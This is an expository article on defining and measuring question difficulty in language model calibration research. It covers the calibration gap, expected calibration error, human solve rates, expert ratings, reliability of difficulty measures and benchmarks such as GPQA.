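# Defining and measuring question difficulty in studies of language model calibration

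## What a calibration study measures and what difficulty can mean in it

A language model can attach a probability to each answer it gives. Calibration research compares those probabilities with how often the answers are right. Long before language models existed, meteorologists checked whether it rained on 70% of the days for which they had forecast a 70% chance, and psychologists ran the same check on people's confidence in their answers to quiz questions. Many papers now report that language models' probabilities match their accuracy less closely as questions get harder.

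That finding depends on what "harder" means. Different researchers call a question hard because few people solve it, experts rated it hard, other models fail on it, or it takes a long answer. These are different properties, and a model's confidence may stay well calibrated as questions get harder in one of these senses but not in another.

### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

*Confidence* is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. Researchers either ask for a number in the prompt or compute one from the model's outputs, such as the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language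 Models* and found that confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right.

The difference between those two numbers, mean confidence minus accuracy, is the *calibration gap*. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over n answers,

gap = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use this formula and this name for their test of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions; Michael and colleagues call the same quantity overconfidence. Here is a small invented example, with the questions in two difficulty groups:

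| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.92 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| Hard | 0.78 | 0.55 | +0.23 |

The model's confidence fell by 0.14 on the harder questions, but its accuracy fell by 0.39. *Calibration degradation* is this kind of growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy from easier to harder groups. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

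Many papers report a different number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

ECE takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 0.95 confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives the other half at 0.65 and gets 75% right. Its gap is zero, but its ECE is 0.10. ECE also depends on the number of bins and is noisy in small groups. A rising ECE therefore does not by itself establish growing overconfidence. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports that average ECE rises from 0.110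 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to 0.632 on the 2025 questions of AIME, a competition for strong high-school math students. Readers have to look elsewhere in the paper for the direction of the error. The six benchmarks compared also include a multiple-choice knowledge test and a programming test, so subject and answer format change along with difficulty.

Some papers use the word "calibration" in yet another sense. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes calibration degrading with difficulty across three sets of medical questions, but it measures AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. AUROC was 0.891 on the set where the model got 80.8% right and 0.506 on the set where it got 14.8% right, so the confidence scores on the second of these sets were useless for separating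 right answers from wrong ones. But a model that gave every answer in that set a confidence of 0.148 would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a calibration gap of zero.

The trend across groups matters because a model's confidence is most useful on questions whose answers people can't check, such as a diagnosis that no test will confirm for months. Nobody can compute the gap on those questions, because measuring accuracy requires knowing which answers are right. So people measure the gap on questions with known answers, see how it changes from easy to hard, and assume that the trend continues. A gap that rose from −0.02 to +0.23 suggests a larger gap on even harder questions, provided that whatever made the checked questions hard is also what sets the unchecked ones apart.

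### Hard for whom, and under what conditions

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) includes a table comparing earlier papers on training with easy and hard examples. Its "Difficult for whom?" column lists people for some papers, models for others, and both for the rest. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues suspect that reliance on human judgments of difficulty is one reason these papers' findings conflict. Calibration studies can also define difficulty for people, models or both, or they can define it by features of the task alone.

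Grouping questions by how well people answer them lets a study test whether calibration fails where people can't check the answers. This is the claim closest to the worry about answers nobody can verify. However, solving a question and checking its answer can differ in difficulty. Few people could find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone with a computer can multiply the factors to check them. In a long legal memo, finding the one bad citation may take nearly as long as writing the memo. The *solve rate*, the share of a stated group that answers a question correctly under stated conditions, is therefore only a stand-in for how well people can check answers.

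The conditions in that definition can change the human pass rate considerably. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had one volunteer answer all their questions with internet access and exactly one minute for each. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial puzzles right, 88% of the multi-step calculations, and 56% of a category that asks for things like the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The last figure would be close to 100% if the volunteer had the book open, and the 88% would surely fall without a calculator or the internet. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, leaves out a human pass rate because it would depend on the financial modelers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and none of these has a standard setting. The benchmark instead gives the expertise each task demands and an estimate of the hours a human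 would need, which seems more honest for work of that kind.

Grouping questions by how *models* perform on them is useful for testing another claim, that a model's confidence drops as it nears the limit of its ability. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference set of eight models that gets it wrong, and stress that the value depends on the set. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered one competition problem with a difficulty of 0.75. When the researchers reworded the problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, Qwen3-8B chose the right option twice, so it is hard to tell from the first success whether the problem was easy for that model. Measuring difficulty for the model tested requires its success rate over repeated attempts, and the result may differ from the difficulty for similar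 models.

The conditions under which a model answers matter at least as much. In tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models that answered without extended reasoning did very poorly on multiplication, while reasoning models did much better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on a single calculation. The number of attempts also matters. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of mathematics problems and counted a success only when one run solved both. The average success rate was 8.2% on a single attempt and 33.3% when any of up to 128 attempts could count. If every pair had an 8.2% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, nearly all of them would have been solved within 128 attempts. The average must therefore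 cover some pairs that models solve within a few attempts and many that they almost never solve. If a study scores confidence in a single answer given without tools, its difficulty measure should also come from single answers given without tools.

Anyone rating a task's difficulty needs to know who would be attempting it. In one analysis in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rated the difficulty of every task twice on a ten-point scale, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate.

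The remaining option is to measure what the task itself demands, such as the number of steps that depend on one another. A study that does this can test whether a model's confidence matches the work a question requires. It might not, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, any error makes the answer wrong, and errors are independent, then its accuracy is 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94 on six-step questions and 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 on sixty-step questions, the two accuracies in the table above. The hard group's confidence of 0.78 would have been right for questions of about 25 steps. This calculation oversimplifies, since real models sometimes catch their own errors, but it gives a definite meaning to "the model underestimates long chains".

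*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates the demands of each question directly. It uses 18 rubrics, each running from level 0 to "5+", for abilities such as logical reasoning and spatial reasoning and for areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A question's levels do not change when a new model comes out. Zhou and colleagues criticize solve rates and item response theory (a family of statistical models that estimates question difficulty and respondent ability together from a table of right and wrong answers) because both depend on the population of models tested, which changes every few months. The demand levels also explain some odd results. For example, one mid-sized reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of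 an olympiad set and 13.3% on the harder half. All three supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but the demand levels for reasoning rise from each to the next.

Five human raters agreed with one another reasonably well on such ratings (an agreement index of 0.70 to 0.91, depending on the scale), and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus. Better evidence that the ratings can be trusted is that they help predict which questions models get wrong. Given one question the model had answered correctly and one it had missed, a simple classifier that used only the annotations gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, and about 75% of the time on benchmarks the classifier had never seen. However, the battery has very few good questions at the top level, where they would be most useful for studying hard questions.

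"Number of steps" should also be used with care as a measure of difficulty. In the preprint of the same work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. Failure becomes more likely, but no single addition is harder and none depends on another. They therefore place this effect on a separate scale, *volume*, instead of counting it as quantitative reasoning. Demand can also increase while length and format stay the same. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) paired easy and difficult versions of the same problems, with identical prompt structure and answer format. The difficult versions stated quantities as products in one task and replaced a visible pattern with a shift of letters in another. Accuracy fell by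 16.9 points in the first task and 56.6 points in the second.

Surface features of the text are poor predictors of difficulty. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) tried to predict human disagreement and model learning from sentence length, word rarity, grammatical complexity and similar features, using a dataset in which readers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the features explained less than 5% of the variation in disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in how readily models learned an item.

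### Five questions that go wrong for different reasons

A question can have a low solve rate without being difficult in any of these senses. Five cases help to keep the reasons apart.

| Question | Why answers go wrong | What would raise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 12-digit numbers | One slip among many linked steps | More working, or a computer |
| Give an obscure person's birth date | The fact was rare or absent in training | Looking it up |
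| Call a fair coin toss | Chance | Nothing |
| "A farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 die. How many are left?" | The wording invites subtraction | Reading again |
| "Who won the championship in 2024?" | The question does not fix which championship | Asking which one |

The multiplication question is difficult in the sense of task demands. Long multiplication takes 144 single-digit products, plus the carries and additions needed to combine them. There are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of numbers of this length, so this pair almost certainly never appeared in the model's training data, though the method appeared many times. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer and require more carries. A model that can run code gets the product at once, so difficulty here again depends on the test conditions.

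Recalling the birth date takes one step, and more reasoning does not help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three tries. A birthday cannot be worked out from a pattern, so accuracy depends on how often the fact appeared in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, they predict that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is *familiarity*, how much exposure a model has had in training to a question's subject, wording or answer. Familiarity can also make a hard problem easy, since a model may recite the answer to a difficult competition problem that it has seen before. A study that sorts questions by solve rate would put the birth date and the multiplication in the same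 hard group. If the calibration gap in that group is large, the study cannot show whether the model misjudges its ability to do long calculations or its knowledge of facts.

Everyone who guesses a coin toss has a 50% solve rate, so the calibrated confidence is 0.5, and a model that gives it has no calibration gap. A difficulty measure based on solve rate alone would label the toss "moderately hard", which makes little sense when the errors come from chance. Michael and colleagues include irreducible chance in their LifeEval questions, in which a model guesses a person's age at death from sex and current age, then says how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They define difficulty as one minus the best score that any answer could achieve. On the one-year questions, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. This is clear evidence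 about whether confidence follows a ceiling that the model could work out, but it is less informative about whether a model can tell when its own reasoning is failing.

A fact that the respondent has no way to know is different from a chance outcome. For example, ConfidenceBench asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which someone who walked past it that day would know. On such questions the volunteer scored 28%, near the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right much more often, so they were underconfident.

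The sheep riddle takes hardly any work to solve, and the answer is nine. A respondent who is misled by the wording confidently answers eight. Different models may well make the same mistake, in which case their answers would vary little even though the solve rate is low. Whether the riddle counts as difficult depends on the meaning in use, because it is hard for the models that fail it but about as easy as questions get in terms of demands. Questions that mislead without also being ambiguous are fairly rare. One ConfidenceBench puzzle involves a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, and someone flips the mug upside down onto a table. Unless the answer options settle whether the marble fits through the hole, that puzzle is partly ambiguous too.

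The championship question, an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), is *ambiguous*, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading and doesn't give enough information to choose between them. The answer "the Boston Celtics" is right for American basketball but counts as wrong if the reference answer is Manchester City, for English football. Nahum and colleagues separate ambiguity from missing knowledge because a model should respond to ambiguity by asking a clarifying question or not answering, and to missing knowledge by hedging or searching. In a calibration study the two look alike because both lower accuracy. Toborek and colleagues list disagreement between human annotators as a measure of human difficulty, but suggest that in their data it came more from ambiguity than from complicated language.

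Any question with an *answer key*, the reference answers against which researchers mark responses, can also have a *key error*, which marks a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. For example, the product of two 12-digit numbers has 23 or 24 digits, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16, so a researcher who builds the key in a spreadsheet will mark correct products wrong. Similarly, a key that stores birthdays with the month first will fail a model that gives the day first. In both cases the question is no harder and the model's confidence was justified, but the measured gap between confidence and accuracy grows.

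### What a usable measure must satisfy

The difficulty measure should not come from the answers that the study scores. Suppose a model gives 0.75 confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 75 right, so it is calibrated. If we label the 25 it missed hard and the rest easy, the calibration gap is −0.25 on the easy questions and +0.75 on the hard ones, and the sorting alone has produced this difference. Real studies are rarely this crude, but milder versions are common. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* ranks its datasets by the tested model's own accuracy. This does limited harm because the outcome is AUROC, but it would be a serious flaw if the outcome were the calibration gap, which is confidence minus accuracy. Bao and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the tested model out of the reference set when they compute difficulty for it.

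It should also be *reliable*, meaning that most of its variation reflects real differences between questions and not sampling noise. Eight reference models is a small sample. If they behaved like independent draws, and half of all such models could solve a question, between two and six of the eight would solve it about 93% of the time, so two equally difficult questions could easily land in different groups.

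The measure of difficulty has to fit the claim. A researcher who claims that a model's confidence is unreliable on questions whose answers doctors cannot check needs to know how well doctors do on those questions, which a difficulty ranking based on language models does not show. Researchers may be tempted to use such a ranking because models are easy to run, but it can differ greatly from a human one. On the two sets of mathematics problems that Bao and colleagues used, the rank correlation between model difficulty and human difficulty was only 0.35 and 0.54.

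The hardest requirement to meet is separating difficulty from familiarity, ambiguity, errors in the answer key and chance. A difficulty score is a single number, and as Cui (2026) points out in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, a researcher can't tell from it what makes the question hard. That takes additional measurements, such as a rating of how unusual the question is, a count of its plausible readings and a check of the key. Zhou and colleagues rate *atypicality* (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books, tests or online), volume and the chance that a guess would be wrong separately from cognitive and knowledge demands, although atypicality and volume are formally among their 18 scales. This helps, but in their battery atypicality and volume correlate highly with the other demands. Hard questions in existing benchmarks also tend to be unusual and long. Statistical adjustment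 can only partly separate these properties, so a study may need questions written to vary them independently.

Solve rates, the error rates of reference models and item response theory all start from right and wrong marks, so they require an answer key and cannot be used where answers cannot be checked. Expert ratings, demand rubrics, step counts, the spread of models' answers and answer length need no key. Extrapolating from verified questions to unverifiable ones requires placing both on the same scale, which only these keyless measures can do. A keyless measure must first be shown to predict accuracy on questions with a key, and even one that does so on exam questions may do worse on open research problems. A study that groups its questions by solve rate can describe calibration very well within the range of its key. To draw conclusions about questions beyond that range, researchers also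 need a keyless measure and evidence that the calibration gap varies with it.

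## Measuring difficulty with human solve rates and expert ratings

Researchers can estimate how hard a question is for people by having people attempt it and counting the correct answers, or by asking experts to rate its difficulty. Expert ratings cost much less to collect than attempts, but they are often poor predictors of how people perform.

### Collecting a solve rate

A solve rate measures difficulty only for the group that produced it. *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a study of school test questions, standardizes its difficulty statistics within each subject and grade, so a low solve rate on a third-grade English question shows only that third-graders find it hard. If half of third-graders solve one question and half of eighth-graders solve another, the second is probably much harder, but a study that pools raw solve rates will put both in the same difficulty group.

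After choosing a group, researchers need to fix the time and tools. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for models that read images, thirty adults answered the same 60 questions. They had no time limit and could zoom in on the pictures, but they could not use calculators, the internet or AI systems, or make scratch drawings. The ban on drawings probably makes the puzzles a test of memory as well. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave six university students 20 competition problems, one hour and no calculator. Scores ranged from 40%, for a student who does not like mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medalist missed two problems only through slips in arithmetic, and might have solved all 20 with a calculator.

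Solve rates also depend on who answers which questions. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) split a Slovene test of implied meaning into questionnaires of 50 examples because the full 300 were too many for one volunteer. The 57 complete responses gave each example at least six answers. If one questionnaire happened to reach better readers, its examples will look easier than they are. StateSight avoids this problem because everyone answered the same questions, so an unusually strong group would raise all the solve rates but leave their order mostly intact. Item response theory can adjust for differences between groups if some questions or respondents overlap.

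The last step is to correct for guessing. On a question with k options, someone who guesses blindly is right 1/k of the time. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses like this, then

share who know the answer = (solve rate − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If people who don't know the answer to a four-option question guess at random, a solve rate of 40% means that 20% knew the answer. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the order of questions by difficulty if they all have the same number of options, so it matters mainly in studies that mix formats. The model's accuracy should not be corrected this way, because the model's confidence should include the chance of a lucky guess.

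### How many respondents each question needs

Ten respondents per question may sound like plenty, and small studies often can't afford more. Suppose that the true solve rates in a set of questions, the ones an unlimited number of respondents would produce, have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their variance is then 0.04. With n respondents, sampling noise adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n to a question whose true solve rate is p. The average of p(1 − p) over the questions is 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.21, so

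reliability = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.21/n)

| Respondents per question | Standard error at a 50% solve rate | Reliability | A true slope of 0.50 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The slope in the last column is the rate at which the calibration gap grows with difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the solve rate. A slope of 0.50 means that the gap is 0.10 larger on questions that 40% of people solve than on questions that 60% solve. If a researcher fits a line to the gap against measured difficulty, the fitted slope will on average equal the true slope multiplied by the reliability, an effect called *attenuation*.

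Extreme solve rates are partly luck. If two people out of ten solve a question, our best guess of its true solve rate is about 30%, not 20%, because questions near the average are more common than very hard ones, and some of them will have been given to people who happened to do badly on them. The questions measured as "hard" are therefore easier as a group than they look, and the model does better on them than it would on questions with a true solve rate of 20%. This means an unreliable measure of difficulty can hide a real decline in calibration on harder questions.

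Noise in the solve rates distorts a comparison between groups of questions less than it distorts a fitted line. If the true solve rates of the questions above are roughly normally distributed, the true gap is about 0.22 larger in the hardest third than in the easiest third, and sorting the questions by ten people's answers gives a difference of about 0.18.

Dividing the slope by the reliability undoes the attenuation on average (0.33/0.66 = 0.50), though it widens the error bars by the same factor. This works for human solve rates because which people happened to take part is unrelated to the model's answers. For a correlation between two noisy measures, researchers divide by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between two sets of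 expert ratings of counseling sessions, with reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.82. The corrected correlation is about 0.86, so the two sets measured nearly the same thing.

Reliability depends on the questions as well as on the number of respondents. If the true solve rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, ten respondents give a reliability of only 0.29. Sampling error can also misclassify questions when difficulty is defined by cut-offs. StateSight labels a question human-easy if at least 80% of participants solve it and human-hard if fewer than 70% do. With thirty participants, a question with a true solve rate of 75% should get neither label, but it has a 35% chance of being labeled human-easy and a 20% chance of being labeled human-hard.

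### Data sets with human results for each question

Exam boards have the large samples of test-takers that AI researchers usually lack. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, released 44 questions from Japan's 2022 national assessment of ninth-graders, which 928,509 students took. The data include the share of students who gave each type of right or wrong answer to each question. The sampling error in these solve rates is negligible, but 44 questions are very few for a calibration study. If the questions are split into an easy half and a hard half, the standard error of a model's accuracy in each half is about 0.1.

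Other collections have more questions. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) uses 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam, with official difficulty values based on item response theory rather than raw solve rates. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several existing sets, including 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students, and 793 English reading questions from Cambridge. It also includes 2,723 SAT questions, but these are labeled only easy, medium or hard, as are the 1,443 college admission questions in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). These labels are enough to sort questions into three groups, but not to compute a solve rate or check how close a question was to the boundary between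 groups.

The medical set looks like the best of these for a study that needs many questions with reliable measures of human difficulty. However, published exam questions may be in the tested models' training data, and researchers who write new ones have to pay for human testing. Wang and colleagues note that reviewing new questions after a field test can take several months or even a year.

### What a solve rate mixes together

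If 40% of a group solve a question, the other 60% may have lacked a fact, lost track of a long chain of reasoning, run out of time, chosen a tempting wrong option or misread a badly worded sentence.

To find out why people fail hard questions, researchers can test a second group under different conditions. If the solve rate rises from 40% to 85% when people may look things up, most of the failures came from missing knowledge. Extra time shows whether people were rushed, and scratch paper shows whether they had trouble keeping track of many steps. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice removes tempting wrong options, but it also removes lucky guesses. Few studies could run all these tests on every question, but running them on a few dozen hard questions would show which causes of failure are most common in that group.

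Some causes of human failure hardly affect a model. For example, people may fail questions because they run out of time, but those questions will be easy for a model that multiplies quickly and has learned the textbook material. If the hard group is full of such questions, the calibration gap may be the same for easy and hard questions. That would be little evidence of how well calibrated the model is near the limit of its ability, because the hard group would contain few questions that test it there.

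Some solve rates are too low for difficulty alone to explain. If a four-option question is so hard that everyone guesses, about 25% of people will get it right. Among 200 people, that is about 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of 6. If only 24 people (12%) choose the keyed answer, the result is more than four standard deviations below what guessing would produce. The formula for guessing then gives −17% as the share who knew the answer, which is impossible, so its assumption that people who don't know the answer guess at random must be false. A tempting wrong option, misleading wording or an error in the key drew people away from the keyed answer.

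Researchers can distinguish a misleading question from one with a wrong answer key by looking at which option people chose and who chose it. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports how often the most popular option is correct, for people and for models. The same check on individual questions identifies suspicious ones, where the most popular option differs from the keyed answer. If most people chose the same unkeyed option but those who did best on the rest of the test chose the keyed answer, the question is probably misleading. If the best respondents also chose the unkeyed option, the key is more likely to be wrong.

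This check needs a fair number of respondents. With only ten, blind guessing produces at most one right answer 24% of the time. The check also doesn't work for free-response questions, where the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero and a solve rate of 0% could mean that the question is very hard.

### Kinds of expert rating

In the simplest scheme, an expert reads a question and rates its difficulty with a number, such as a score from 1 to 3 or a predicted percentage of students who will solve it. A predicted percentage is better for research because it refers to a particular group of students, so researchers can compare it with the percentage of that group who solve the question.

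Many benchmarks come with *ordered levels* instead. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each problem in MATH, their set of 12,500 competition problems, a level from 1 to 5, following the website Art of Problem Solving. The first few problems of a middle-school contest are often level 1, while problems from AIME are level 5. However, the levels are relative to the subject, so the hardest prealgebra and precalculus problems are both level 5, although prealgebra is generally easier. Researchers who pool all level 5 problems therefore mix different difficulties, and they should at least check that the mix of subjects is similar at each level. Epoch AI, a research group, used two other scales to study models' results in mathematics competitions. It notes that Art of Problem Solving's ten-point scale rates whole contests, and so doesn't distinguish between the problems in a contest, while a scale by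 the US olympiad coach Evan Chen rates single problems but covers only the two hardest contests.

School grade is another common label for difficulty. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) counted science questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. In a second test, they compared high school questions with college questions. A question's grade depends on when schools teach the topic, so more adults may well miss a trick third-grade question about magnets than a routine eighth-grade question about cells.

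Cognitive-skill schemes rate the kind of thinking a question requires. The version of *Bloom's taxonomy* that Hase and colleagues used has five levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing and evaluating. *Depth of Knowledge*, which Kordi and colleagues also compared with model difficulty, runs from recall at level 1 to extended thinking at level 4. A question asking for an obscure birth date gets the lowest level on both scales, although hardly anyone can answer it. These schemes are useful for testing whether calibration changes with the kind of thinking required, but their ratings are not predictions of how many people will answer correctly.

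Experts can also make *pairwise comparisons*, in which they see two questions and say which is harder. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a scale. It gives each question a position d and assumes that

P(judges pick i as harder than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(dᵢ − dⱼ))

When judges pick the harder question in each of many pairs, a computer can find the positions on a difficulty scale that best fit their choices. If two questions are one unit apart, judges should pick the higher one as harder 73% of the time, and if they are two units apart, 88% of the time. Comparing every pair is impractical for large sets, since 200 questions make 19,900 pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends collecting only a small share of the pairs, which is enough to place all the questions on one scale if chains of comparisons connect them. The scale measures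 how hard judges think the questions are, and Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, criticizes studies that treat positions on it as if they were difficulties measured from students' answers.

*Completion time* is sometimes measured and sometimes estimated, which makes it another expert rating. The hours that MBABench-2.0 gives for its spreadsheet tasks, for example, are estimates. Hase and colleagues mention longer solving time as one thing that could make a problem hard, but none of their seven measures uses it.

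Solve times are misleading if they leave out people who never finish. Suppose ten people have an hour to try a problem. Three solve it, after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and seven don't. The median among those who solved it is 20 minutes, which makes the problem look easy, but the median for the whole group is over an hour. Researchers should therefore count unfinished attempts as "more than 60 minutes". Even then, time can't distinguish a problem that needs one hard idea from one that needs fifty easy sums. I expect time to be most informative for long practical tasks, where a pass or fail shows little about how much work was involved.

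### How well ratings predict solve rates

Experts' difficulty ratings are often poor when they haven't seen any student results. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to predict the percentage of students who would correctly answer each of 112 true/false questions from two machine learning exams. The professors knew the field and the kind of students, but had not taught the courses. The rank correlation between their predictions and the real solve rates ranged from −0.01 to 0.24. On both exams, every professor's typical error was larger than the error from predicting the average solve rate for every question. This comparison is a little unfair because the professors had not seen the real averages, but the rank correlations don't depend on knowing the averages and are also weak.

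The professors' predictions correlated moderately with one another, so they seem to have shared a view of what makes a question hard, but students' results mostly did not match it. Agreement between raters therefore does not prove that a difficulty measure works. Averaging several raters reduces the errors that differ between them. In the counseling study, one rater had a reliability of 0.53 and the mean of four had 0.82, as the standard formula for averaging predicts (4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53)). But averaging does not reduce the errors that raters share, and the average of the three professors' predictions was no better than the best professor's.

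Training does not ensure that experts judge difficulty accurately. Bejar concluded in *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* that experts rating a test of written English did not reach high accuracy even after extended training. In *The impact of repeated item development training*, medical teachers who had been trained repeatedly made predictions that had a correlation of only 0.144 with the actual difficulty of their questions.

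Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports correlations between expert ratings and measured difficulty from about zero to 0.9. In one study, individual judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, and in two others, pooled group judgments reached 0.72 to 0.83. Showing experts some student results can also help. In one case, this raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66, but the experts were rating the same questions whose results they had just seen, so the gain doesn't show that they became better at judging new ones.

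Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, argue that earlier expert estimates were disappointing because experts had rated questions one at a time. When their own judges ranked SAT mathematics questions in sets of seven, the rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.8 with real difficulty. Kolesnikova and colleagues are more cautious about this explanation because they found no study that ran both procedures independently with human experts and scored them in the same way.

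Benton also cautions that correlations rise when a set contains both very easy and very hard questions, because these are easy to tell apart. Judging by its reported figures, the SAT study's predictions of solve rates would have been off by about 19 percentage points. A study of a test for transport managers had a correlation of only 0.18, but its predictions would have been off by about 17 points, because the solve rates varied less.

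Benton also estimated how many students' answers would measure difficulty as well as an expert scale does. For six British school exams in mathematics, each with over 5,000 candidates, scales from pairwise comparisons correlated with the real results at 0.26 to 0.57. In most cases this was about as good as the answers of one randomly chosen student, and the answers of five students were almost always better. This agrees with the table above, where the reliability with one respondent is 0.16, so a single person's answers correlate with the true solve rates at √0.16 = 0.40. Matching an expert scale with a correlation of 0.8 would take about nine respondents.

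In the earlier example, where the hardest third of the questions had a gap 0.22 larger than the easiest third, sorting by a rating with a correlation of 0.4 would show a difference of about 0.09. This assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the model's behavior, which may be false. Experts probably overrate the difficulty of questions with long sentences and technical terms, and a model may lower its confidence on the same questions. The model would then appear suitably cautious on questions rated hard, while the questions that look easy but trip people up, where overconfidence is most likely, would be in the easy group.

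### GPQA and the choice of measure

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. The benchmark's creators tested two groups of people on them, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Correcting for guessing lowers the 65% to 53% and the 34% to 12%.

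Expert accuracy measures how hard the questions are for people with the right training, and gives some assurance that the questions have defensible answers. Non-expert accuracy measures how well an intelligent outsider does with a search engine and half an hour. Someone trying to check a model's answer outside their own field is in a similar position. If a model is overconfident on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, non-experts are exposed to errors that a specialist could catch. If experts also fail, the question is either extremely hard or flawed.

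GPQA's solve rates are much more reliable for the whole set than for single questions. GPQA Diamond, the subset that most model developers report, contains the 198 questions that two experts both got right and most non-experts got wrong. Two experts can only produce a solve rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. If 65% of experts would solve a question, the chance that two experts both get it right is 42%, so many equally suitable questions must have been left out of Diamond by chance. Sorting GPQA questions by so few answers will heavily attenuate any measured relationship with difficulty.

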